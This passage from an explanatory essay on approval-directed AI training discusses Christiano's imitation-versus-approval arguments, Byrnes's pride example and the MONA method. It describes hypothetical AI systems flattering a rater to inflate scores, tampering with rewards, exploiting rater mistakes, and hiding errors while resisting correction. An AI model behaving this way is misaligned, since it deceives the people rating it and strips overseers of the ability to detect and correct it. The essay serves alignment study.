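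Approval does remove one strong reason to manipulate people. Suppose Hugh would rate a plain answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, but hearing flattery puts him in a good mood and raises all his ratings by 0.2. An AI trained to collect high ratings will flatter him, because that earns 0.7 instead of 0.6. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both answers in the same mood. Whether that mood is good or bad, Hugh rates the plain answer 0.1 higher, so Arthur gives it. For this to work, Hugh must sometimes rate actions that Arthur didn't take.

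Byrnes gives pride as a human example of this. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest, but the Hugh in Alex's imagination is appalled by the plan as soon as Alex thinks of it. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a capable mind can work this way, but says he doesn't yet know how to build an AI that does.

MONA, a 2025 training method, applies a similar principle. It trains each action on a human's approval of that action and gives no credit for later rewards. A guest on the podcast AXRP (2025) explained that a plan to tamper with the reward then gains nothing from the high scores that would follow. If the overseer doesn't understand how the tampering works, the early steps look pointless and earn little approval. The protection is weaker if those steps look useful for some other reason.

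### The dangers that return with maximisation

Approval-directed agents choose the action with the highest rating, so they maximise something. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano accepted maximisation as the sensible fallback when exact imitation is impossible, and the only one anybody really understood at the time. He described two forms. The AI can infer what a person wants from her behaviour and bring it about, or it can maximise a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. A rater would presumably score stacking the blocks slowly high and knocking them down low, so either form would get the robot to work.

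Building an AI to maximise outcomes brings back the danger of a capable AI with a slightly wrong goal, which also has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. Building it to maximise a rater's score for each action is less dangerous. Christiano expected such a system to "fail gracefully". If Hugh, the rater, felt apathetic and rated everything carelessly, Arthur, the AI, would work carelessly too, and someone would soon notice unless Hugh had approved of hiding the problem.

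But a search for high ratings can exploit the rater's mistakes, as it can with any flawed reward. One participant in an online discussion argued that this makes approval much riskier than imitation. Another replied that a person whose approval has flaws must also have flaws in her behaviour, which imitation would copy. The first answered that her behaviour is safer because a human mind doesn't search hard enough to reach options it can't judge reliably.

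Christiano proposed to address this by making Arthur's thinking approval-directed as well. Arthur would then carry out each step of a calculation because Hugh would approve of that step, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for errors in his ratings. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without introducing goals inside it. He also pointed out that an outsider might enter false ratings. If Arthur learns from examples and expects those ratings, that expectation could influence its behaviour before anyone enters them.

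Christiano thought developers could use different methods for different systems. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* recommends approval for weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation for very powerful ones, which can copy the user successfully. The difficult systems are strong enough to manipulate people but not to imitate them, and he expected practical AI to be like this.

In his later comments he leaned further towards maximisation. By the time of the email discussion about copying a person with help, he and the research group Ought had moved from imitation to approval as the training signal. He still thought it might help to limit the KL divergence from an attempted imitation, or to have the person meet the AI halfway. But he argued that developers would have to fix an overseer's weaknesses anyway, because an AI that doesn't search over many actions for the best one can't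 compete with an AI that does. One reader replied that a search run by the overseer is still safer than one run by the training process, since the overseer knows the situation and can decide how far to search.

Christiano mostly hoped to make overseers harder to fool by splitting each question into small parts and giving the parts to many copies of the overseer. He acknowledged that this would remove only the weaknesses that come from the human, and that developers would have to deal separately with those that training introduces.
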